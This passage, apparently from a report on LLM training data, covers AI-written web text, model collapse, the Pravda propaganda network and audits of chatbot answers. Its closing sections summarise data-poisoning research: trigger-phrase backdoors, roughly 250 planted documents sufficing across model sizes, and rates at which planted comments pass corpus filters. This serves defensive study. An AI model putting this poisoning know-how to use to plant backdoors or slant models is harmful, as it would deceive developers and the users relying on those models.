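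Filtering didn't stop the models from using information in a prompt, such as a passage containing the answer. A post-training safeguard helped prevent this, but none of the defences withstood further training combined with supplied passages. The models were also small and not trained as assistants, so the results may not carry over to commercial chatbots.

Removing toxic text has been less successful. In earlier studies, models trained without it were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts because only a small part of the corpus contains them, while a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on precise knowledge. If so, TildeOpen's builders had a harder task, because a favourable attitude to a government is more like a tendency than a fact. Waight and colleagues' experiment suggests that a model can learn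 such an attitude even from ordinary web pages.

### Machine-written pages in the crawls

Builders also have to decide what to do with text that no person wrote. C4 already contained some in 2019. Its largest source by tokens was Google's patent website, which machine-translates foreign patents into English. Dodge and colleagues found that more than a tenth of C4's patents came from offices that require a language other than English, though people may have translated some of them.

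Chatbots have since made machine-written text far more common. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl archives between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that about 24 percent of pages in the latest archive with at least 500 characters of main text contained text that a language model had written or edited.

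Counting the pages that a detector flags would give the wrong answer. If a share p of pages contains AI text, and the detector catches a share a of those and wrongly flags a share b of the others, it flags

$$a\,p + b\,(1-p)$$

of all pages. Suppose that 10 percent of pages contain AI text and that the detector catches 90 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of the rest. It would then flag 13.5 percent of all pages. Visokay and colleagues combined two detectors and corrected for both kinds of error. They estimated how much the detectors missed from texts of known origin, and relied on pages from before 2022, when AI text was rare, to estimate how often they raised false alarms.

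| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Sites most central in the web's network of links | 11.6% |
| Sites least central in that network | 27.5% |

The overall share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from February 2023 to January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. At these rates, the share would have been about 11 percent in January 2025, just after the last crawl in Dolma 3. Dolma 3's share before filtering should be lower, because most of its 104 crawls are older.

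These figures count pages rather than words, and include pages that a model only edited. They also describe the crawls, not the corpora that builders make from them. A builder who favours university and government sites will probably end up with less AI text. A quality filter could have the opposite effect. For example, Dolma 3's filter was trained partly on chatbot conversations, so it may give high scores to pages written in a similar style.

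### What happens when models train on model output

In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues described "model collapse", which can occur when each new model trains on text from the previous one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that each model produces rare things less often, so the next one learns less about them, and the output eventually becomes repetitive.

A simple example shows why rare subjects go first. Suppose that one document in a corpus of 1,000 describes a village festival, and that a model reproduces the corpus's proportions perfectly. If the model writes 1,000 new documents, the chance that none of them mentions the festival is

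$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

A successor trained only on those documents cannot learn about the festival. A subject that fills 100 of the original documents would almost certainly survive. Real models may lose rare subjects faster than this, because they tend to favour common patterns.

If the builder keeps the original corpus and adds the 1,000 new documents to it, the festival is still there, although its share may fall by half. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) cites two 2024 studies which found that keeping enough human text can prevent or weaken collapse. According to *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), keeping real data can stop a model's errors from growing without limit. But its results also suggest that fine-tuning on machine-written examples can strengthen what a model already does well and weaken what it does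 badly.

Some theoretical work is more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that a model can stop improving as its corpus grows if as little as 0.1 percent of the corpus is machine-written. It also mentions a complaint that researchers use "model collapse" to mean several different failures, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Large experiments so far show that the kind of machine-written text matters. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. They compared ordinary web pages with pages that a model had rephrased and textbook chapters that a model had written from scratch. With large training sets, models trained on one third rephrased pages and two thirds ordinary pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary pages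 alone.

Training on rephrased pages alone was no faster than training on ordinary ones, and training on textbooks alone was clearly worse. The best share of rephrased text was usually around 30 percent, the same as in Nemotron-CC. Rephrasing probably works better partly because each rephrased page starts from a web page, so obscure subjects are less likely to disappear.

Kang and colleagues tested only one round of training on machine-written text, whereas model collapse builds up over several. They also judged the models mainly by average loss, which could improve even as a model lost rare knowledge, such as facts about a village festival.

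A builder who rephrases pages knows which text is machine-written and can control its share, unlike someone who downloads a new crawl. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that the proposed remedies for collapse assume that the builder controls the process, knows which model wrote the text or has reliable labels. Older crawls, such as those in DCLM-Pool, are a partial solution because they should contain little chatbot text, but they lack information about later events.

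AI text in training data may do the most harm to speakers of small languages. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues that machine-written text can more easily outweigh a small body of human writing, and that the main danger is narrower models rather than models that write gibberish. Machine-written text is also harder to filter out in these languages. One of Visokay and colleagues' two detectors caught only 15 percent of the AI text in their non-English test, so they used that detector only on pages containing English.

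## The Pravda network: websites written for chatbots to read

Some of the automated pages in the crawls may have been published so that models would be trained on them. Researchers suspect this of the Pravda network, a group of websites that machine-translate articles and Telegram posts from pro-Russian sources and republish them day and night. ("Pravda" is Russian for "truth".) If they are right, Pravda's operators want their text to reach models, whereas China's official scripts did so only as a side effect.

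The operators' intentions are hard to establish. Researchers can more easily test whether the network's text reaches training corpora and whether it changes chatbots' answers. These are separate questions, because a chatbot that searches the web can repeat a Pravda article that no model was trained on.

### How large the network is

In February 2024 Viginum, the French government's service for countering foreign information operations, reported on five of the sites. It traced them to TigerWeb, a company in occupied Crimea, according to Shumlianskyi's *Russia 'Infected' Chatbots with Propaganda* (2025). A year later, *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), by the American Sunlight Project, a Washington non-profit, counted 182 web addresses belonging to 97 distinct sites. Most of the sites target a country, but others target a language, NATO or the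 French president. The sites publish nothing original, and their usual sources include the state outlets RT and TASS and various Telegram channels. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, has found 207 false claims on them, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

The figure of 3.6 million articles, which news reports often give as the network's output in 2024, is a projection from early 2025. The American Sunlight Project picked ten of the 97 sites at random and counted what each published in 48 hours in January or February 2025. The average was 213.4 articles per site, which comes to more than 3.6 million a year for the whole network.

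Ten sites are a small sample for this estimate. The Serbian-language site alone published 1,112 of the 2,134 articles, and without it the same calculation gives about 2 million articles a year. But the sample missed some of the busiest sites, including the American one, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, so the researchers think their estimate is too low. The American Sunlight Project's press release gave a more cautious figure of "at least 3 million".

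The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, estimated that the network published about 6,000 articles a day in 2024 and up to 23,000 a day in May 2025, according to Pulse Z. The total for 2024 would be about 2.2 million. These figures count copies and translations, so the number of different stories must be far smaller.

### Why researchers think it is meant for machines

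People seem to make little use of the sites, which have no search function, poor formatting and unreliable scrolling. Some get only about 1,000 visitors a month, while RT's site gets more than 14.4 million visits, according to NewsGuard figures reported by the German broadcaster DW. The Pravda network's English site has a robots.txt file and a sitemap, a list of its pages, which help crawlers find its articles. This is only weak evidence that the sites are meant for machines, since ordinary news sites also publish sitemaps so that search engines can find them.

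The most direct statement of such a plan comes from John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow. He told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI", as Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) report in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. The remark shows that the idea was circulating in Moscow, but not that the people who run the Pravda sites share it. Propagandists also have a reason to exaggerate their influence, to justify their budgets.

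The American Sunlight Project considers two other explanations. The operators may want to saturate the internet with pro-Russian material. Or they may be counting on the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe a claim more readily after seeing it repeatedly. Automated copying and translation are so cheap that the operators may not have had to choose among these aims.

### Does the text reach training corpora?

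The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, searched Common Crawl for the network's pages. The whole archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later, according to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026). The site itself grew even faster, so the crawler was collecting only part of it.

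The total is still small, even after a thousandfold increase. If all 40,000 articles were in one monthly archive of about two billion pages, they would make up one page in 50,000. DFRLab expects that they will "almost certainly" skew future models' answers on matters of interest to Russian foreign policy, but offers no measurement to support this. The expectation is more plausible for subjects that few other English pages cover, and for languages with less text, though DFRLab counted only the English site.

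An archived page still has to pass a corpus builder's filters. Deduplication should remove an especially large share of the network's pages, since the network copies everything, but a translation doesn't count as a duplicate of its original. A builder can also block the network's addresses, which the American Sunlight Project publishes as a spreadsheet, but the same articles would remain in the corpus wherever the original outlets had published them.

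The network's claims can also reach training data through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Almost four fifths of the links were on pages in Russian or Ukrainian. An editor who relies on a Pravda article may repeat its claims on a page that corpus builders trust, although the link itself doesn't bring the article's text into a corpus.

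DFRLab tested whether Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta, had trained on articles from several sources. The researchers gave the model each article's opening sentence and checked whether it could produce the rest. Base models suit this test because post-training can keep a chatbot from reciting text it has memorised.

| Source | Pages in Common Crawl | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|
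| An RT article of January 2023 on supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Nearly the whole article |
| "Reliable Russian News", a site of Russia's Doppelgänger campaign | Nearly 10,000 | Nothing |
| Articles on the sites of Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that spread state media under other names | Many, but the ones checked had no article text | Nothing |
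| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Yes, with text | One release nearly word for word, and some firms' phone numbers |

The Glassbridge articles failed because Common Crawl saved empty pages. The sites load the articles' text with JavaScript, code that runs in the reader's browser, and Common Crawl's program doesn't run it. The press releases on the same sites don't need JavaScript, and the model could recite one of them, from a Chinese state broadcaster about its documentary on the Iraq War. The model may have learned it from another site, though, since companies usually send press releases to many sites at once.

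The Doppelgänger result is harder to interpret. Meta's filters may have removed the pages. But models mostly reproduce passages that appear many times in their training text, so the pages could also have been in the corpus but repeated too rarely for the model to reproduce them.

None of these results concerns Pravda's own text. Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023, before most of that text existed, and DFRLab had no newer open model large enough to test. Dolma 3 probably contains very little from the English site either, because its last crawl dates from December 2024, when Common Crawl had only just begun to collect many of the site's pages. The RT article shows that state news can pass a large developer's filters and stay in a model's weights, but it is still unknown whether Pravda articles have done so. DFRLab also cites an experiment in which 250 planted documents were enough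 to compromise a model, but that experiment tested backdoors, which are behaviours set off by a trigger phrase, rather than the factual claims a model makes.

### The first audits of answers

Sadeghi and Blachez carried out the best-known test of chatbots' answers for NewsGuard in March 2025. They took 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread and put each one to ten chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55 percent of the 450 responses, debunked it in 48.22 percent and gave no real answer in 18.22 percent, according to Gizmodo's *Russia Is Grooming Global AI Models to Cite Propaganda Sources*. Seven of the ten cited Pravda articles as sources.

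The citations show that Pravda pages reached these chatbots through search. The 33 percent figure doesn't show how much difference the pages made, because chatbots also repeat false claims unrelated to the network. In August 2025, NewsGuard tested chatbots on false claims from the news in general, and they gave wrong answers 35 percent of the time. By then they had stopped declining to answer, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. A better test would match each Pravda claim with an equally obscure false claim that the network had never published, and compare how often chatbots repeat each kind.

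Other researchers repeated part of NewsGuard's test a few weeks later and got a much lower figure. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok with 13 prompts in April 2025. The researchers entered each prompt into each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers, or 5 percent, confirmed a false claim. The number of answers that cited a Pravda site depended heavily on the type of prompt.

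| Prompts | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| 3 on broad claims that reputable media had widely debunked | 96 | 0 |
| 5 taken from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 |
| 5 on very specific claims that closely matched Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

Nearly all of the 34 citations came from Copilot. Four of them supported the false claim. In about ten others, the chatbot didn't endorse the claim but presented the Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives the site more credit than it deserves.

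The researchers also object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts, that the prompts were obscure and meant to get past safety filters, and that it counted claims the chatbots had flagged as disinformation together with claims they had simply repeated. Their own study has a weakness too. It asked 13 questions 32 times each, which gives a good estimate of how chatbots respond to those questions but a much poorer one of how they respond to Kremlin claims in general.

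### Data voids

The researchers attribute the pattern in their table to data voids, which are subjects with so few reliable pages that whoever writes about them dominates the answers. The term originally described a problem with search engines. A search for a well-known event returns newspapers and encyclopedias, but a search for a named laboratory in an Armenian town may return only pages published by whoever made up the story.

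They present this as an alternative to "LLM grooming", the theory that Russian actors are deliberately feeding falsehoods to large language models. If grooming had worked, they argue, chatbots would cite Pravda sites in answer to all kinds of questions, not just narrow ones. This argument is only partly convincing, because someone who wanted to influence chatbots with little effort would write about subjects that nobody else covers, which would produce the same pattern as in the table. The researchers acknowledge that people can create data voids on purpose. Their results are good evidence that the network hasn't changed what chatbots say about the war in general, but little evidence of what its operators intended. Riddle, a publication on Russian affairs, also sees no contradiction between these results and NewsGuard's, on the grounds that false stories do best on obscure subjects until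 they attract attention and rebuttals.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, points out in *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) that leading newspapers usually charge for access or block AI crawlers. A chatbot may therefore face a void on a subject that reporters have covered thoroughly, and find only the version from state outlets, which are free.

The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a non-profit that rates websites, tested data voids in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). GDI asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely mention. Each model gave 128 answers on false or contested claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70 percent of its answers and Mistral in 71 percent.

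One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. GDI says this never happened, so newspapers had no reason to write about it, while Russian state media reported it as a fact. Mistral answered yes, adding only that the Russian Ministry of Defence was the source. Claude also gave the ministry's account, but said it had found only Russian state media reports and no independent confirmation. Mistral's answers also varied over eight attempts, from finding no evidence of the capture to stating it as settled.

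Both answers repeat the claim, but they would leave a reader with quite different impressions. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Mistral presented it as true in 48 percent and Claude in 28 percent. That works out to about 34 percent of all Mistral's answers and 20 percent of all Claude's, which is still a lot but far less than the roughly 70 percent that repeated a claim.

GDI also tried blocking a list of 191 sites from Claude's searches. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the block and for only one with it. But Claude agreed with the false claim about as often either way, in 10 of the 34 answers in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect. Still, blocking known sites may not help much if other pages carry the same story and nobody has published a rebuttal.

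### How the choice of questions changes the result

*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes the largest audit so far, which the two published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December. Their software generated 6,000 questions, some from Kremlin propaganda and some from ordinary news reports about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five leading models. Fewer than 10 percent of answers to the propaganda questions agreed with the propaganda, one of the lowest figures from any audit, and the rate was lower still for the news questions. More than half of the answers that gave the Kremlin's view of an event also cast doubt on it. The answers sometimes cited Pravda sites, but cited reliable news sources far more often.

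In July 2026, Demos, a British think tank, tested five models on claims from a different source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation looks like a human rights group, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary force, founded it, and the EU and the United States have sanctioned it. Demos asked the models in English, German and French about 50 claims from the foundation's articles, such as a story that Ukraine puts dead soldiers into meat products. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that the models endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate in 16.6 percent of answers. In another 30.9 percent, they discussed the subject without revealing that a source was under sanctions. They rejected or debunked the claims in 52 percent. OpenAI objected that Demos had used a model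 that OpenAI has since retired and had offered only to developers.

| Audit | Questions | Answers | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 false claims from Pravda sites, each asked in three ways | 450 | Repeating the claim | 34% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 13 prompts, 10 of them very specific | 416 | Confirming the claim | 5% |
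| Demos, July 2026 | 50 claims from a sanctioned organisation | 3,000 | Endorsing the claim or treating it as legitimate | 16.6% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 | Repeating the claim, with or without a warning | 70–71% |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 questions from propaganda and news | Nearly 90,000 | Agreeing with the propaganda | Under 10% |

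Much of this spread can arise without any difference between the chatbots. Suppose that a share v of an audit's questions fall into data voids, and that a chatbot repeats false claims at a rate $f_v$ on those questions and $f_o$ on the others. The audit will report a rate of

$$v f_v + (1-v) f_o.$$

Suppose a chatbot repeats false claims on 70 percent of the void questions and 3 percent of the others. An audit made up entirely of void questions would find a rate of 70 percent. The rate would be 33 percent if void questions made up 45 percent of the audit, and 5 percent if they made up 3 percent. A newspaper could correctly report any of these rates for the same chatbot.

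The subject and wording of a question both affect how often chatbots cite Russian sources. ISD tested ChatGPT, Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini in 2025 and found pro-Kremlin narratives or links to Russian sources in 18 percent of answers, according to Riddle. ISD reports that questions about peace talks drew twice as many citations of Russian state sources as questions about Ukrainian refugees. A speaker at a March 2026 event described similar tests in which the share of such citations rose each time the questions became more biased (FDD's *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026)). The language of the question made little difference to ISD's results, whereas Waight and colleagues found that it did matter in their work on China.

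Greene and Shapiro blame the earlier high figures mainly on a lack of scale. But a small sample makes an estimate less precise without biasing it up or down, and the Misinformation Review study found far fewer repeated claims than NewsGuard's despite being slightly smaller. *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, a preprint of the study, makes a stronger criticism. Earlier auditors did not explain how they chose their questions, so nobody could tell what the percentages applied to.

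The choice of questions can't fully explain why the audits' results differ. Ten of the 13 prompts in the Misinformation Review study were very specific, and chatbots still confirmed few of the claims. Part of the reason is scoring, since that study counted only answers that confirmed a claim, while GDI also counted answers that repeated it with a warning. Timing may also have mattered. Five of the prompts came from NewsGuard's report, which had been in the news for weeks, so articles about it may have filled the voids that NewsGuard had found. The auditors also tested different models, with different search tools.

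Some reports use even looser measures. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda by generating reports* (2026) repeats the FDD's widely quoted finding that "state-aligned propaganda appeared in 57 percent of responses". That figure counts citations of state-aligned media, so a chatbot that cites Al Jazeera for an accurate fact could add to it. By contrast, an Estonian government institute ranks models on whether they avoid taking positions on subjects that Russia uses in its propaganda, according to Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026).

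Only the AI companies know how often ordinary users ask about data voids. Most people who ask about the war probably ask about things that newspapers cover, so Greene and Shapiro's figures for news questions are the best available guide to what they see. GDI's figures are more relevant to someone who reads a strange rumour on Telegram and asks a chatbot whether it is true, who may be exactly the person that whoever started the rumour hopes to reach.

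### Companies and campaigners who write for chatbots

Businesses as well as governments want chatbots to find their pages. Companies now sell "generative engine optimisation", which makes a page more likely to appear in a chatbot's answer, as search engine optimisation does for search results. According to Miller, in *AI Manipulation*, more than 50 companies offer it, and one forecast has the market growing from about $1 billion in 2025 to over $17 billion by 2034, though such forecasts tend to be optimistic. Hannah Perry of Demos told Nilsson-Julien that the industry creates new pages about brands and edits existing text on Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia.

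The concern is that hostile states could use the same skills as these companies, though Carl Miller, who worked on the Demos study, does not accuse the companies of working for such states. Nilsson-Julien reports that the Demos team attributes the Foundation to Battle Injustice's success with chatbots to hundreds of small technical details that make its pages look like those of a genuine human rights group. If the team is right, a few well-disguised pages could influence chatbots more than Pravda's millions of clumsy ones.

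DFRLab found that Llama had memorised press releases, which shows that commercial text can also reach a model's weights. When given the name of one company, the model produced the company's phone number and web address. This could happen without anyone planning it, because firms have long paid to spread press releases across many sites, and every extra copy makes memorisation more likely.

In *The Next Information War Is Already Here*, Robinson urges allies in American politics to publish clear, crawlable answers to their opponents' attacks, in the words voters are likely to use when they ask a chatbot. Robinson argues that if campaigners stay silent for fear of spreading an attack, as they used to, the chatbot now has only the opponents' pages to draw on. The Misinformation Review study recommends something similar for the public good: search companies and reputable news organisations should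 work together to fill data voids before others do.

Filling data voids won't correct every mistake, because chatbots also get well-documented facts wrong, such as the date of a national election. Robinson notes that before Scotland's 2026 election, Demos found that chatbots gave misinformation in answer to about a third of its test questions, including invented candidates and wrong dates for the election.

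## Planted documents: how many are enough, and how many get through

The Pravda network publishes millions of articles, but someone with a narrower aim may need far fewer. "Data poisoning" means placing text in a training corpus to change how the resulting model behaves. Many experiments plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. A model with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests because the testers don't know the phrase.

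Recent experiments suggest that the number of planted documents matters more than their share of the corpus, at least for simple behaviours. Early studies assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make larger corpora safer because the attacker would have to plant more text. Planted documents must also survive crawling and filtering before any model trains on them, and most would not.

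### The fixed-percentage assumption

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. In most of their experiments, they planted 0.1 percent of those tokens. Three kinds of planted text created backdoors, in which a trigger made the model write gibberish, repeat its prompt or comply with harmful requests. A fourth kind needed no trigger and made the model prefer one product to another or get a fact wrong.

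All of these effects except compliance with harmful requests were still measurable after post-training. Some models wrote gibberish in response to every prompt that contained the trigger, while their other answers were as fluent as those of clean models. This backdoor survived even when only 0.001 percent of the tokens were planted.

In a modern corpus, 0.1 percent is a lot of text. In Dolma 3's training mix, that would be 5.9 billion tokens, about two and a half times what Wikipedia and Wikibooks together contribute.

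An earlier paper, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), estimated that an outsider could have altered 0.01 percent of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large image datasets, for $60. It also estimated that malicious edits could have reached 6.5 percent of the documents in a snapshot of English Wikipedia, although limits on editing would probably have kept a real attacker below that figure.

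The researchers did not alter any of these datasets and found no evidence that anyone else had. They found three suspicious websites in one image collection, but one showed advertisements and belonged to a company that resells web addresses, and the other two still had their original owners.

Zhang and colleagues applied the Wikipedia estimate to the corpus for an early OLMo model. Wikipedia made up 4.3 percent of that corpus, so an attacker could have controlled up to 0.27 percent of it, more than the 0.1 percent used in their experiments. In Dolma 3, Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply only 0.04 percent of the tokens, and the same calculation gives about 0.003 percent. If the risk depended on this percentage, the growth of web corpora would have removed most of it.

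### The same 250 documents at every size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested the assumption directly. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Each size trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computation efficiently, and the two smaller sizes also trained on half and double that amount. The researchers planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each corpus and trained every combination three times.

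The planted behaviour was again gibberish after a trigger. To measure it, they used perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model would be choosing among at each step, so it is low for ordinary prose and very high for random text. The researchers counted a backdoor as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. With 250 planted documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size, but with 100 the backdoor failed.

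The average planted document had 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them had 420,000. The largest models trained on 260 billion tokens, about as many as Talkie's corpus contains, so the planted documents made up 0.00016 percent of their training text.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 planted documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
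| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The share falls more than twentyfold from the first row to the last, but the backdoor worked about equally well in all four. If the largest models had needed 0.1 percent, the attacker would have had to plant 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length.

In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues used planted samples to make Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, switch from English to German in response to a trigger. They resumed its training from a saved halfway point and varied the share of planted samples from 0.1 to 5 percent. Models trained on the same number of planted samples switched languages about equally often, whatever the share.

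Fine-tuning gave a similar result. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 planted examples to learn to switch languages more than 80 percent of the time. The total number of fine-tuning examples, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000, made little difference.

### Why the count can matter more than the share

Larger models train on more clean text, which could dilute the planted documents, but they also need fewer examples to learn something. Souly and colleagues suggest that these two effects partly cancel out.

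The way pretraining works suggests a further reason. As with the sentences that begin "Most sheep are", training pushes the model towards the proportions that the corpus has after a particular run of words. If n planted documents continue a phrase one way and m other documents continue it differently, the planted continuation's share is

$$\frac{n}{n+m}.$$

Clean text dilutes planted text only where it contains the same phrase. If no clean text contains the phrase, m is zero and the share is 1, however large the corpus is. If the phrase is an ordinary one that occurs once in every million tokens, it occurs 12,000 times in a corpus of 12 billion tokens, and 250 planted documents supply 2 percent of its continuations. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, they supply only 0.1 percent.

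Even when training rewards a pattern, a model has to see it often enough to learn it, which may be why 100 documents were too few. Souly and colleagues think the number of separate weight updates that include planted samples matters. Models update their weights after each batch of text, and they needed more planted samples in total when many fell in the same batch.

The share does matter for a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training text without planting a backdoor, then measured how much worse the models predicted clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed

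$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

where ε is the corrupted share, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Halder and colleagues used larger shares than most backdoor studies, because they wanted to measure overall damage.

A backdoor can leave a model's general performance almost unchanged, so a developer who looks only at standard test scores could miss it. Souly and colleagues gave one of their altered Pythia models eight standard tests, and every score was within one percentage point of the original model's.

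### How far the result extends

The number 250 applies to one simple behaviour, producing gibberish, which is easy to learn and more of a nuisance than a danger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the experiment doesn't prove that 250 documents could plant a complex behaviour, such as leaking data, in a leading commercial model.

Those models are also much larger than any in the experiment. *Gaperon* (2025) went somewhat further, training French and English models of up to 24 billion parameters. It planted harmless triggers that switch the model from English to French or German, so that other researchers could study them. With 25,600 samples for each trigger, the switch worked over 89 percent of the time in the smallest model and over 98 percent in the two larger ones. This shows that a backdoor can work at that size, but not how few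 documents it would take.

When Souly and colleagues continued training their backdoored Pythia models on clean text alone, the trigger slowly became less effective but did not stop working. It weakened faster or slower depending on how the planted samples had been mixed in, and the researchers could not explain the pattern.

Souly and colleagues also imitated post-training by fine-tuning the models on German questions with English answers. This reduced the switching almost to zero in Pythia. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had acquired the backdoor during fine-tuning, about 100 such examples reduced it to below 30 percent. But these examples taught the model the opposite of the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what that behaviour is can't be sure of choosing suitable examples. They also did not test a realistic post-training process.

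*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a fuller training process, with fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, all on clean data. A harmful backdoor survived this process in models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and was stronger in the larger ones. But in a single test with 2,500 planted documents, ten times as many as in the gibberish experiment, the largest model showed the behaviour on only 1.4 percent of test prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. The number of documents needed therefore seems to depend heavily on the behaviour and on how much training follows.

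### How much planted text would reach a corpus

Souly and colleagues put their documents straight into the training data. An outsider can only put text on the web, where a crawler may miss it or a filter may remove it. Graf and colleagues estimated how often text in public comments would get through. They worked on stored copies of real pages rather than live websites, replacing the comments with their own text and running the pages through the extraction program and filters used for Dolma 3.

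| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| The page passes the language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages | 0.13% |

Each percentage applies only to what passed the previous stage. The three filters together keep 5.5%, so the overall rate is 3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5%, or about 0.13%. This is the estimated chance that any given page in the crawl could carry a planted comment into the final corpus.

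Graf and colleagues point out that this is more than Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067 percent. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but the first figure is the share of crawled pages that planted comments could reach if somebody posted on every page with a comment section, whereas Wikipedia's is a share of the documents actually in the finished corpus.

The estimate could be too high for other reasons. The researchers detected comment sections from the code of stored pages, which doesn't show whether a site blocks automated posts. In a separate count, only 23 percent of the pages with comment sections let visitors post without an account. If an attacker could use only those pages, the estimate would fall to about 0.03 percent.

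Deduplication may also remove more than the study suggests. It made no difference in the researchers' sample, but that sample came from a single crawl. Dolma 3 drew on 104 crawls, which contained many copies.

The filters showed little sign of recognising planted text. They kept 7.2 percent of the pages with ordinary comments and 5.5 percent of those with planted ones, a difference the researchers do not consider significant. These filters assess whole pages for poor or unsuitable writing, not for attempts to influence a model.

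The study found that advertisements, another way for outsiders to put text on other people's pages, don't reach the corpus. Among more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 crawled pages, 93 percent were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement. Like Glassbridge's articles, the advertisements are loaded with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's program doesn't run. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that runs JavaScript, most advertisements appeared in separate frames whose text can't be read from the page itself. The little text they could extract came from the advertising software, not from advertisers.

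### Brand preferences

Text that reaches the corpus may still have little effect on the finished assistant. To test this, Graf and colleagues planted slanted product comparisons that favoured Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. Like many false claims, these comparisons need no trigger, since the model should show the preference whenever someone asks about the brands.

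They trained models of five sizes and measured how often each gave the higher probability to the statement favouring the planted brand, using new pairs of statements that were identical except that the brand names were swapped. Models trained without planted text did so in 51 to 57 percent of cases, whether before or after instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning). The table shows how many percentage points planted text added to that figure when it made up 0.1 percent of the corpus.

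| Parameters | Base model | After instruction tuning | Part of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | 40% |
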